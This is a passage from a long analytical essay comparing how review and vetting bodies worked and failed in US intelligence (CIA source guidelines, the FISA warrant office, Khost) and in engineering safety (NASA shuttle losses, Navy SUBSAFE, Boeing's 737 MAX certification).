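According to Bagley, the new leaders gave sources the benefit of the doubt, and colleagues came to mock suspicion as "sick-think". The CIA recruited more Soviet agents, as Prados's count indicates, but it also began to make the opposite mistake of trusting sources that hostile services controlled. It later learned that Cuban intelligence had controlled all its sources in Cuba. Epstein told Hoffman and Ostermann's conference that in the 1980s and early 1990s the CIA kept sending the president reports from Soviet sources after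 learning that the KGB probably or certainly controlled them. He said it did so because nobody wanted to discredit years of work. Royden rejected the idea of a large deception but accepted that the KGB had occasionally passed on small pieces of false information.

In 1985 the Soviet Union began to arrest the CIA's best agents, whom a CIA officer, Aldrich Ames, had betrayed. Angleton's staff had been dismantled by then, but there is no sign that his methods would have caught Ames, since the mole hunt never found a mole on the CIA's permanent staff. Ames sold his secrets for money, and Royden doubted that any service can stop one of its officers from deciding to do that. However, a former Senate staff member told the conference that counterintelligence had seemed less effective after Angleton left.

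In a June 1975 report to Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, Angleton proposed giving counterintelligence at least a tenth of the manpower of the CIA's operations directorate. Its officers would have separate reporting channels and would answer to station chiefs in name only. Royden, writing 36 years later, recommends nearly the reverse, arguing that no counterintelligence officer should have unfettered authority and that counterintelligence should be only one part of an operational decision. Royden also recommends keeping experienced specialists at the working level while senior officers rotate, and barring defectors from reading files beyond what they themselves reported.

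The CIA has since changed its rules for vetting sources and its view of who should do the vetting. John McLaughlin, a former senior CIA official, told Hoffman and Ostermann's conference that giving counterintelligence to a separate office lets everyone else assume they needn't worry about it. Schuett and colleagues have the same concern about AI ethics boards. McLaughlin wanted every officer to think about deception, "just short of paranoia". Royden agreed, but said that officers who run agents don't always do this part of the job well and sometimes need a sceptical outsider to check their judgment.

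## Clearance rules for sources and warrants in US intelligence

Angleton's staff checked whether foreign sources were genuine. By the mid-1990s the CIA also had to check whether they had committed murder, and it set a rule for recruiting those who had. At the Justice Department, an office vetted the FBI's requests for secret wiretaps. Critics of the rule and the office said that officers had stopped asking for things they needed. Defenders of both replied that almost nobody who asked had been refused.

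### Guatemala and the 1995 guidelines

In March 1995 the *New York Times* linked a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll to the killings of Michael DeVine, an American innkeeper, and Efraín Bámaca, a guerrilla leader whose wife was American. President Clinton ordered a review by the Intelligence Oversight Board, a presidential panel. Frederick Hitz, the CIA's Inspector General from 1990 to 1998, writes in *Unleashing the Rogue Elephant* that the board and his own investigators both concluded that neither the colonel nor any CIA employee had been involved in the murders.

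The Intelligence Oversight Board's *Report on the Guatemala Review* (1996) describes several CIA sources who, according to credible allegations, ordered, planned or took part in crimes such as assassination and torture while they worked for the agency. The CIA knew of many of these allegations at the time. When its officers in Guatemala asked for permission to recruit one man, they failed to remind headquarters that he had already been accused of an assassination. Before September 1994, the CIA had dropped only one of these sources mainly because of human rights concerns.

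The board put much of this down to incentives. Regional managers and station chiefs informally weighed a source's crimes against his usefulness, and the CIA judged them on how many productive sources they recruited and kept. In 1989 the CIA had introduced a system for re-examining its sources, but in a 1994 survey only 9 per cent of the operations directorate's staff thought promotion panels rewarded good work on it. Even diligent work would have missed the abusers, because the system screened for double agents and for sources who weren't worth their pay.

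In 1995 John Deutch, the CIA's director, ordered changes that became known as the 1995 guidelines, although the board dates the written guidance to February 1996. An officer who wanted to recruit or keep a source with a record of serious abuse or crime now had to argue that the intelligence justified it. Headquarters had to approve, and some cases needed a waiver from the director.

Human Rights Watch (2001) stressed that the guidelines did not prohibit such recruitments and only required approval. The Intelligence Oversight Board described the policy as a general bar to which senior officials could grant exceptions. Both describe the same procedure, but the board's version makes it clearer that the burden of proof lay with the field officer.

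The CIA also reviewed its existing sources. Democracy Now! reported that it dropped about 1,000, including 100 human rights abusers. The other 900 were probably mostly unproductive. As Hitz explains, the head of operations had concluded at the end of the Cold War that the CIA had more sources than it needed, so it might have dropped many of them anyway.

### The requests that nobody sent

Congress set up the National Commission on Terrorism to assess how well the country was dealing with the threat. In *Good Intelligence is the Best Weapon Against International Terrorism* (2000), the commission found that the guidelines had deterred and delayed the recruitment of useful informants and made the CIA rely too heavily on foreign intelligence services. It also said they had contributed to the worst fall in morale since the 1970s, and reported that a significant number of officers had resigned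 or retired early.

The CIA replied that headquarters had never refused such a request. Its spokesman, Bill Harlow, repeated this six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to News On 6's *CIA says no bars to recruitment of people with unsavory backgrounds*.

Members of the commission had already answered this point at a June 2000 hearing, recorded in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the National Commission on Terrorism* (2000). The chairman, Paul Bremer, said the problem was "a form of self-censorship that goes on in the field", which serving officers had described to the commission. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, said headquarters might well have accepted every recommendation it received, but the question was what officers chose to recommend.

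They were right that a refusal rate of zero can't settle the matter, but it weakens the complaint that officers held back because they expected a refusal. Any who did were mistaken, and would presumably have found out after a few years of hearing that colleagues always got approval.

But an officer may not propose a source even if he is sure headquarters would approve. Suppose he has 40 weeks a year for recruiting. An ordinary source takes four weeks, and a source with a violent record takes six, two of them for paperwork. He can then recruit ten ordinary sources or six violent ones. If his promotion depends on the number he recruits, he will never propose a violent one unless it counts for at least one and a half times as much, so headquarters may receive no such requests even if it would approve them all.

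Hitz says, roughly, that the rule was supposed to help officers argue for keeping a valuable spy with a bad record, but they had more work overseas than they could finish, and it was apparently easier to let the relationship lapse than to seek a waiver. A subcommittee of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence reported in *Counterterrorism Intelligence Capabilities* (2002) that field officers complained that the process was cumbersome and that asking for a waiver did nothing for their careers. They did not complain of refused waivers.

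The rule's burden also depended on the target. Woolsey told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that a bad government includes plenty of decent people, some of whom volunteer to spy on it, whereas people join a terrorist group because they want to be terrorists. A rule about violent records would then affect a minority of candidates inside a foreign ministry but nearly all of them inside a terrorist organisation. He compared candidates inside terrorist groups to Mafia witnesses. Sammy Gravano admitted to killing 19 men, and American prosecutors gave him his freedom in return for testimony against his boss, John Gotti.

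Officers in the CIA's Counterterrorism Center told congressional investigators after the September 11 attacks that they hadn't seen the agency's guidelines on recruiting sources as an obstacle to recruiting inside al-Qaeda. None of those interviewed blamed the guidelines for the lack of a source in al-Qaeda's inner circle. Efforts to recruit such a source grew more aggressive from 1999, while the guidelines were in force. There were also other good reasons why these efforts failed. Osama bin Laden's associates were bound by family ties and shared war service, and many lived in Afghanistan, where the United States had no official presence.

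Low morale is even harder to attribute to one rule. Aldrich Ames's arrest in 1994 had humiliated the clandestine service, and many analysts quoted by The Independent attributed the CIA's self-censorship to past controversies and its low morale to Ames. Officers had also seen colleagues suffer for what happened in Guatemala. An officer who read about those cases might have avoided recruiting murderers in 1996 even without a new rule.

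Both groups of witnesses had interests at stake. Many managers at headquarters told the House subcommittee that the guidelines caused no extra work, but managers could not know about requests that field officers never sent. Field officers could know about these, but they also had reason to blame a shortage of sources on paperwork rather than on other causes. The commission's published chapter gives no count or example of abandoned recruitments.

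The guidelines probably discouraged some recruitment. Claiming that they cost the CIA a source who could have warned of the September 11 attacks would require much more evidence. Some of this effect on recruitment was also intended, since the CIA had been paying men accused of murder for information that, as Hitz recalls, wasn't very useful.

The commission proposed exempting terrorist informants from the 1995 guidelines but still vetting them, using the older test of whether a source was reliable, well placed and valuable. One member, Jane Harman, said she would have preferred to clarify the guidelines and keep applying them to terrorist recruits. It is unclear how strict the older test was. In *CIA eases rules on recruiting informants* (2001), an unnamed official told the Associated Press that field officers had needed no approval for recruitments before 1995, while the commission described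 a long-standing process that gave managers adequate guidance.

The CIA loosened the rules in October 2001. The Associated Press reported that an officer could now recruit a source with information on terrorist threats immediately, then had a few days to inform the head of the clandestine service, who still had to approve. According to Hitz, the CIA dropped the director's waiver but kept a written record of why each such person was on the payroll. The change removed the wait but still required an officer to take responsibility for the decision.

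*Congress damns US intelligence agencies for 11 September failure* (Cornwell, 2002) quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Saxby Chambliss, complaining in July 2002 that the CIA had still not rescinded the guidelines. Senator Richard Shelby agreed that they should be rescinded, but told AccessWDUN (2002) that the system had become a lot more flexible.

### The office between the FBI and the court

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the FBI needs an order from a secret court to tap the telephone of a suspected foreign spy or terrorist in the United States. In the 1990s, the FBI's applications had to go first to the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which decided whether they were ready for the court.

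The National Commission on Terrorism found that the office demanded more evidence than the law required. For a foreigner without permanent residence, the Act required probable cause to believe that the person belonged to an international terrorist organisation. The office also wanted evidence of wrongdoing, or specific knowledge of the group's terrorist intentions. It generally treated a suspect's past activities as irrelevant. The department's Criminal Division, by contrast, helped investigators work out what evidence they needed for an ordinary wiretap and how to get it.

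Juliette Kayyem, a member of the commission, refused to endorse this section. She told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that she saw no sign that the FBI had been held back. The number of secret wiretaps had never been higher, she said, and the court had denied one of the nearly 14,000 requests the FBI had made since the Act passed. She added that no federal court had yet thrown out an indictment because an application lacked probable cause.

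The figure of one denial in 14,000 supports her position less than it seems to, because it counts the court's refusals and the complaint was about the office. If the office had forwarded applications with a 99 per cent chance of success, the court would have denied about 140 of them. A single denial suggests that the office sent only near-certainties, that the court was lenient, or that the court quietly returned weak applications for more work. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many requests the office turned back and how many requests agents never wrote.

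Her other figures are more useful. The number of wiretaps was rising, so the office had probably not stopped surveillance, though it may have slowed the increase. The perfect record in criminal courts also had some value, since a careless application could ruin a prosecution years later.

Some of the delay came from a shortage of staff, and the commission recommended many more for the office. In the weeks before the millennium, when the government feared several attacks, the department got applications to the court promptly and, according to the commission, without lowering the legal standard. Kayyem did not object to more staff, but she warned against treating practice before the millennium as the normal standard, because officials would relax it further in the next emergency.

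### How the wall grew

The office also came to control what the FBI could tell prosecutors. The government could use the secret court only if its primary purpose was to gather foreign intelligence, and it needed an ordinary warrant to build a criminal case. If agents and prosecutors worked together too closely, a judge might decide they had used the secret court to avoid the rules for criminal searches. Hitz notes that the government never obtained ordinary warrants against Ames. His lawyer planned to challenge that, which would have tested the issue, but the case never went to trial.

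*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) describes how the office, worried that it might lose the Ames case on this point, began to regulate the flow of information to prosecutors. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for sharing such information. The office became the gatekeeper, although the procedures did not give it that role. It warned that it would stop presenting the FBI's applications to the court if it could not control what reached prosecutors, and much less information reached them after that.

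The office had no formal authority over these conversations, but it had authority in practice because the FBI could not get a warrant without it. A reviewer who controls something a team badly needs can apparently extend that control to other things without a change in the rules.

FBI agents then restricted sharing more than the office had. Reno's procedures covered contact between agents and prosecutors, and left agents free to talk to one another. But a deputy director of the FBI told agents that sharing too much could end a career. Many came to believe they could not share anything from a secret wiretap with colleagues on criminal cases, and some applied this even to intelligence that had not come from one. People called the restrictions "the wall", and by then most of them existed only in agents' understanding of the rules.

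Real mistakes made the fear worse. In 2000, prosecutors preparing for a trial over the bombing of two US embassies in Africa found factual errors in the FBI's applications. One application wrongly stated that the target was not under criminal investigation. The court eventually barred an FBI agent from appearing before it again, and other agents became reluctant to vouch for applications. The FBI and the warrant office let many wiretaps on suspected al-Qaeda agents expire because they weren't completely sure the renewals would be accurate. The FBI renewed most of those that expired after March 2001 only after the September attacks.

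Agents had often failed to check the facts they supplied, but FBI staff blamed the office and the court for demanding so much detail that mistakes became likely. The complaint had some merit, because the office later shortened its standard al-Qaeda application for this reason. Longer applications give careless agents more chances to make errors, and punishing those errors makes careful agents reluctant to sign.

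The most famous example dates from August 2001, when the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected terrorist who became one of the September 11 hijackers, was in the United States. A New York agent investigating the bombing of the warship USS *Cole* wanted to join the search, but an FBI analyst told him that the wall prevented it. The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have looked for al-Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case, and the National Security Agency had already agreed to let him see its information.

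The same month, agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a flight school, and wanted to search his belongings. The Justice Department's Inspector General reconstructed the case in a 2004 review of the FBI's handling of intelligence before the attacks. The agents feared that if they were refused a criminal warrant, a later request to the secret court would look like an attempt to get round the refusal, so they tried for an intelligence warrant. Lawyers and supervisors at FBI headquarters thought the evidence linking Moussaoui to a foreign power was too weak and never sent the application to the warrant office, so that office's files would contain no record of a request or a refusal.

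Congress weakened the wall in October 2001 with the USA PATRIOT Act, which Hitz describes as letting intelligence and criminal investigators consult each other and requiring only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. The following year, a special appeals court ruled that the 1978 Act had never required such a separation. Still, the office had reason to be cautious in 1995, because several ordinary courts had adopted the primary-purpose test and nobody knew how a judge would apply it to a case like Ames's.

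### Reports without a warning

While the warrant office was tightening its checks, the CIA was discovering that it had barely checked some of its own reports. Ames's betrayals had allowed the KGB to turn some of the agency's Soviet sources or replace them with its own people. The CIA division that handled these sources knew or suspected that the KGB controlled some of them, but kept sending their reports to the rest of the government.

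Agency rules required a warning on reports from suspected double agents. In 1995 Deutch disclosed that the CIA had sent out 95 such reports without an adequate warning. The CIA believed that 35 of them came from sources under Soviet or Russian control, and 11 of those 35 had gone to presidents.

Leaving out the warnings was nearly the opposite of Angleton's practice of attaching one to almost every Soviet source. The officers responsible for the reports seem to have believed that they had screened out the false material. They feared that a warning would make readers ignore valuable information, and the Pentagon was pressing them for more of it. Only these officers could tell readers where a report came from, so analysts elsewhere in the CIA had to rely on their description of the source. When the CIA removed a senior officer who had left out the warnings, his successors left them out too,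 so the arrangement was probably a bigger cause of the problem than the officer himself.

The damage is disputed. Senator Arlen Specter suggested that the reports had distorted large weapons purchases. Deutch judged that the effect on such decisions ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin". A Pentagon review found no purchase or policy that the tainted reports alone had shaped. The KGB may have passed on true information to make its agents believable. That would explain why the officers found the reports so useful, but it wouldn't have helped a president who didn't know to be careful with them.

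Hitz, the Inspector General, held 12 people responsible, including three former directors. Deutch declined to blame the directors but criticised seven officers, only one of whom still worked for the CIA. The directors protested that nobody had told them about the problem and that Hitz's own 1991 inspection of the division had not highlighted it. If they were right, checking individual reports against their sources would have caught a fault that a general inspection had missed.

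### Khost

On 30 December 2009, CIA officers gathered at a base near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, to meet a promising source, a Jordanian doctor named Humam al-Balawi. Jordan's intelligence service had recruited him and sent him to Pakistan, and he claimed to be close to Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command. No CIA officer had met al-Balawi before, but guards let his car into the base without searching him. He detonated a bomb he was wearing, killing seven Americans working for the CIA, his Jordanian handler and the Afghan driver.

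In October 2010, CIA director Leon Panetta published the conclusions of an internal task force, which found that the CIA had not fully vetted al-Balawi or taken sufficient security precautions. A few weeks before the meeting, a Jordanian intelligence officer had warned a CIA officer in Jordan that al-Balawi might be working for al-Qaeda. The CIA officer suspected the warning came from rivalry among the Jordanians and did not pass it on. Panetta said the failures occurred in several parts of the agency and that he could not assign responsibility to any one person or group.

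Vetting al-Balawi properly would have required someone to decide whether he was sincere, which the CIA had found very hard in Nosenko's case. A search might have insulted a genuine source, and the officers wanted him to feel trusted, but it would have worked whatever they believed about him. When a simple physical check will detect the most serious threat, making it compulsory is safer than letting the people most invested in the source decide whether he needs it.

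The reforms included a counterintelligence vetting cell inside the CIA's Counterterrorism Center. Being close to the operations they check probably helps the reviewers hear warnings in time, but they also share a chief with the operators, and that chief wants the operations to succeed.

### Who paid for a mistake

| Case | What people attempted | What they reported | Who bore the cost of a mistake |
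|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 guidelines | Probably fewer approaches to violent sources | Only requests that headquarters went on to approve | The officer, if a source disgraced the CIA; the public, if nobody recruited a useful one |
| Warrant office | Fewer renewals of wiretaps in 2001 | Less to criminal agents and prosecutors than the rules allowed | Agents, if the court found an error; the public, if a lead went nowhere |
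| Double-agent reports | Continued use of doubtful sources | Intelligence without the required warnings | Readers, at first; a few officers years later |
| Khost | A first meeting with an unvetted source | A warning that never left Jordan | The people at the base |

Under the guidelines and the warrant office, individuals risked blame when a bad source or warrant was approved, but hardly any when a good one was blocked. An officer who recruited a murderer might be named in a newspaper, but nobody would ask him about a man he had decided not to approach. The National Commission on Terrorism found that FBI agents and CIA officers were buying personal insurance against lawsuits over their official work. Under those conditions, people hold back even when the reviewer is lenient. The officers behind the double-agent reports had the opposite incentive, because they got credit for reports immediately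 and any blame came much later.

Khost fits this pattern less well. The officers at the base had the most to lose from wrongly clearing a source, and they still let al-Balawi in. They were eager for a source who might lead them to al-Zawahiri, and the man who had heard the warning was in another country and in no danger. Exposing people to the consequences of a mistake evidently doesn't help much if someone else has the evidence of danger.

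Almost everything known about these cases comes from inquiries that began after something had gone wrong. Investigators in 2004 knew which of the FBI's many leads had pointed to a hijacker and could trace it back to the conversation where it stopped, which an agent in August 2001 could not have done. They had little reason to look for weak leads that the wall rightly kept out of criminal cases, or for wiretaps that the office was right to refuse. The National Commission on Terrorism is less open to this objection, because it criticised both the guidelines and the warrant office in June 2000, fifteen months before the attacks.

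Each inquiry also tended to recommend the opposite of what had just failed. After Guatemala, where the CIA had kept sources it should have dropped, the oversight board praised stricter approval. After September 2001, Congress wanted looser rules, and after Khost, the CIA added vetting again. None of them had to estimate how often the new rule would cause the opposite mistake, which would have required examining cases where nothing had gone wrong.

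## Safety authority at NASA, in the US submarine force and at Boeing

NASA, the US space agency, lost two space shuttles to faults that its engineers had already seen on earlier flights. Its reviewers should have found it easier than the CIA did to settle arguments with evidence, because engineers can test a seal or a weld, while the CIA had no comparable way to test whether a defector was sincere. The US Navy's submarine programme and the aircraft maker Boeing organise their reviews differently, and their safety records also differ.

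### Challenger: nobody invited the safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center against launching in the cold. Marshall challenged the advice and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, whereas they usually had to prove it safe.

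The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, realised after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference, and none of them sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the launch site, most safety staff reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttles for flight. Marshall's head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware.

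Safety staff had also helped reduce the reporting they received. Until 1983, Marshall had to report every problem and trend in flight-critical hardware to the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center. Johnson's safety director then proposed dropping most of this requirement, later explaining that it was unproductive once the shuttle was in regular service. In 1984 and 1985, only one person at Johnson, a flight-control engineer, was sent Marshall's monthly problem list.

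Engineers found damage to the seals in these joints on only one of the first nine flights but on more than half of the next sixteen. Nobody put these figures together, and Marshall's head of reliability said afterwards that the pattern would have been obvious if they had.

One test of the seals was probably making the damage worse. Technicians raised the gas pressure in the joints, which sometimes blew holes in the protective putty and gave hot gas a path to the O-rings. Jesse Moore, who ran NASA's space flights, heard at a review that the higher pressure would reduce the damage. Nobody told him about the holes, or that damage had appeared in all four nozzle joints tested that way.

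The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that as the problems with the booster joints grew, NASA played them down in briefings and reports. Most of the paperwork still listed the joint as having a working backup seal, although NASA had reclassified it in 1982 as having none. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted the commission's criticism of a tendency at Marshall Space Flight Center to contain serious problems and solve them internally. A safety officer with a veto would probably have received the same misleading briefings.

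### Columbia: the safety staff were in the room

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its wing during launch. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers refused. On 1 February the damaged wing failed during re-entry and all seven astronauts died.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers required engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board thought managers should instead have required proof that the shuttle was safe. This time safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were largely silent.

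The Rogers Commission asked for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created an office whose head reported to the agency's administrator, but the safety staff at its centres still got most of their money from the programmes they checked, so a programme's budget partly determined how much safety work it could "buy". In 1990 Congress's auditors recommended that NASA fund these staff centrally, but it never did.

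One official at Johnson Space Center advised the shuttle programme's manager on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was partly reviewing his own work. The headquarters safety office had to sign the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. But safety staff couldn't do their own detailed analyses, so they had to accept the programme's analysis or argue against people who almost always knew more. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had some formal authority to block a launch but little real authority.

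The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's figures show how heavy the paperwork had become. NASA tracked 5,396 hazards, and 4,222 of them were in categories where failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers, meaning formal permission to depart from a requirement, for 3,233 of these. More than 36 per cent of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

NASA waived the rule for three quarters of the most dangerous items because it couldn't redesign or replace those parts, and refusing every waiver would have grounded the shuttle. The failure to review old waivers is better evidence of a weak system than the number granted, since a waiver that made sense in 1990 might not have after ten more years of foam strikes.

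This paperwork didn't get the bad news to the people who needed it. The main problem database included only the foam strikes that somebody had formally declared anomalies. During Columbia's flight, worried engineers emailed colleagues about the damage, but their messages never reached the mission's managers. Some worked after hours to simulate a landing with burst tyres, which the board took as a sign that they were reluctant to raise the problem officially. The team spent 40 minutes presenting its assessment to one group, but the managers got a three-minute version at their meeting. The team disclosed in the last line of one slide that the foam was far larger than anything used to calibrate the damage model. The actual ratio was about 400 to 1.

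### What NASA did with the proposed authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body allowed to waive them. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, in a remark quoted by Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards across the whole shuttle and independently verify that the shuttle was ready before each launch. Headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

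This would have given the reviewers access to evidence as well as the right to refuse. If they could declare a foam strike an anomaly, for instance, a project manager could no longer keep it out of the database.

One of the board's models was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force from the design stage onwards and then certifies that they are ready to launch. The board credited it with helping to keep the failure rate to 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The two groups may have flown different rockets, so the reviews may explain only part of the gap.

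NASA adopted the idea in a modified form. By 2005 it had set up a technical authority under its chief engineer, in which named engineers held warrants to make decisions in their own fields. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved much of this authority to the engineering organisations at NASA's centres. These organisations remained separate from the programme managers, and either side could take a disagreement to the administrator.

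Before the shuttle Discovery's flight in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended waiting until the agency had redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery landed safely, but that doesn't show they were wrong about the risk. Unlike the engineers during Columbia's flight in 2003, they had made their case directly to the person making the decision, and he had to overrule them openly.

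### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The board's other main model was the US Navy. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) described the probable cause to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint failed, water flooded the engine room and shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

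During the Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard had tested joints with ultrasound, but only as far as it could without delaying the ship. It tested 145 of about 3,000 joints and found 14 per cent of those 145 substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints on the submarine would have been substandard.

The Navy created the SUBSAFE programme two months later. It aims to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. Three separate offices share the work.

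| Office | Its job | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Technical authority | Sets the safety requirements and decides whether to allow an exception | Does not run the programme's budget or schedule |
| Programme manager | Manages cost, schedule and performance, and assembles the evidence for certification | Cannot waive or adapt a safety requirement |
| Submarine safety office | Runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work | Does not have the final say on technical requirements |

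Before a submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official in front of the other two offices. Any of them can stop the certification until someone resolves the problem. The official who signs is not entirely independent, since the managers of new submarine programmes report to him. But he has to deal with any dissent and confirm that all the offices agree.

The burden of proof is on the people who did the work, who must produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as signed weld records and test results. According to Sullivan, without it there can be no certification, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The Navy keeps this evidence for the life of the submarine.

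A benchmarking report by NASA (2002), finished a few weeks before Columbia's last flight, describes the Navy's submarine audits in detail. Some check whether a shipyard's methods are sound, and others check a single submarine. For a submarine leaving a major overhaul, auditors check a broad sample of the work and then trace at least three critical components through all their records. The Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine runs its own audits first, and must complete 95 per cent of the relevant work packages before it can request a Navy audit.

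Shipyards also have to report their mistakes. Portsmouth held about 140 formal inquiries a year into problems with non-nuclear work, and had 24 hours to warn other shipyards of a problem that might affect them. Managers could not use the results of an inquiry to discipline a worker, but a worker who failed to report a mistake could be punished.

Reporting a fault also had fairly mild consequences. An unresolved fault delays a submarine, but the Navy still wants it and will pay for the repair. Engineers should therefore be more willing to report faults than they would be if the safety office could cancel their project. However, the available accounts are mostly official. Sullivan was in charge of the technical requirements, and the Navy reviewed NASA's report before publication. An anonymous survey of welders would be better evidence of how often people keep quiet about faults.

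### What the loss record can show

Sullivan reported in October 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and the Navy believed SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has sunk.

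The comparison is less impressive without the primitive submarines of the early twentieth century. Only three of the sixteen losses came after the Second World War, and the third was the Thresher. It is fairer to exclude the Thresher too, because the count of safe years starts with its loss. That leaves two losses in almost 18 years, a rate that would produce four or five in the next forty. If losses happen at random at that rate, the chance of seeing one or none in forty years is about 6 per cent. The Navy probably did become safer, but the drop in losses could have been luck.

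Even if the improvement was real, many things besides the veto could have caused it. The Navy restricted how deep its submarines could dive until they had been recertified. It also changed their design, the way shipyards controlled materials and the training of everyone involved. Every year, headquarters staff still had to listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The loss record can't show how much of the improvement came from the veto and how much came from other changes, such as better pipes.

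The clean record also continued while the programme was deteriorating. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy set up the independent safety office in its present form only in 1985, and no certified submarine sank in the 22 years before that. Auditors found the decline before any certified submarine sank, which is a good reason to judge a safety programme by its audits as well as its accidents.

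### The price of a narrow and strict programme

SUBSAFE is strict partly because its scope is narrow. It doesn't cover fires, weapons or the reactor, which have separate safety programmes, or whether a submarine can carry out its mission. A SUBSAFE certificate would therefore have given little information about the risk of a fire like the one on the submarine Bonefish in 1988.

NASA gives few cost figures. It reports that major overhauls took between 10 and 20 months, but most of that time presumably went on repairs and new equipment that the submarines needed anyway. The Navy found some of its maintenance requirements from the late 1960s too cautious, and planners later used decades of reliability data to replace them and save money. The Navy also lets shipyards approve small departures from the rules within set limits. After an overhaul of less than six months, the shipyard and the fleet,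 rather than headquarters, audit the submarine.

Keeping enough good reviewers is also difficult. In the late 1990s the Navy's sea systems command was losing about 750 engineers a year. By 2002 it had hired 1,000 for a net gain of 300, and Sullivan still worried that it would not have enough to oversee submarine construction. A technical authority whose engineers know less than the contractor's would soon be in the same position as NASA's safety staff.

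### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that an American airliner meets its safety rules. The manufacturer must show that the design complies, but the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees check the evidence and approve it on the agency's behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has done this under an Organization Designation Authorization. The employees who approve designs, now called unit members, represent the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries.

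The main argument for delegation is cost. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, however, 39 per cent of the employees who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the 737 MAX published the results. The survey doesn't show how many employees approved something they should have refused.

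Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor had activated MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated activation and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't report this to the FAA, although some of its employees who represented the agency knew about it.

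Boeing had a strong reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. It had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did. The minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They also record a proposal to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to this.

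Boeing later made MCAS more powerful. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training was necessary. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022. The group's members worked for the FAA rather than Boeing, but that didn't protect them from being misinformed.

Boeing's tests of MCAS were too narrow. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when MCAS moved the tail surfaces, but had not simulated the sensor failure that caused the movement and set off several other alarms at the same time. A test like this may satisfy the rules but leave out what makes the real emergency difficult.

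After the crashes, Congress made it illegal to interfere with unit members and ordered an expert review, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the management of unit members, which made interference harder, but that opportunities for retaliation remained, particularly through pay and the ranking of employees for layoffs. It also found that senior managers and other employees described the company's safety culture differently.

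In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that an employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the member had found that the plane did not meet the standards. The allegation suggests that the pressure continued, but also that at least one reviewer was willing to refuse.

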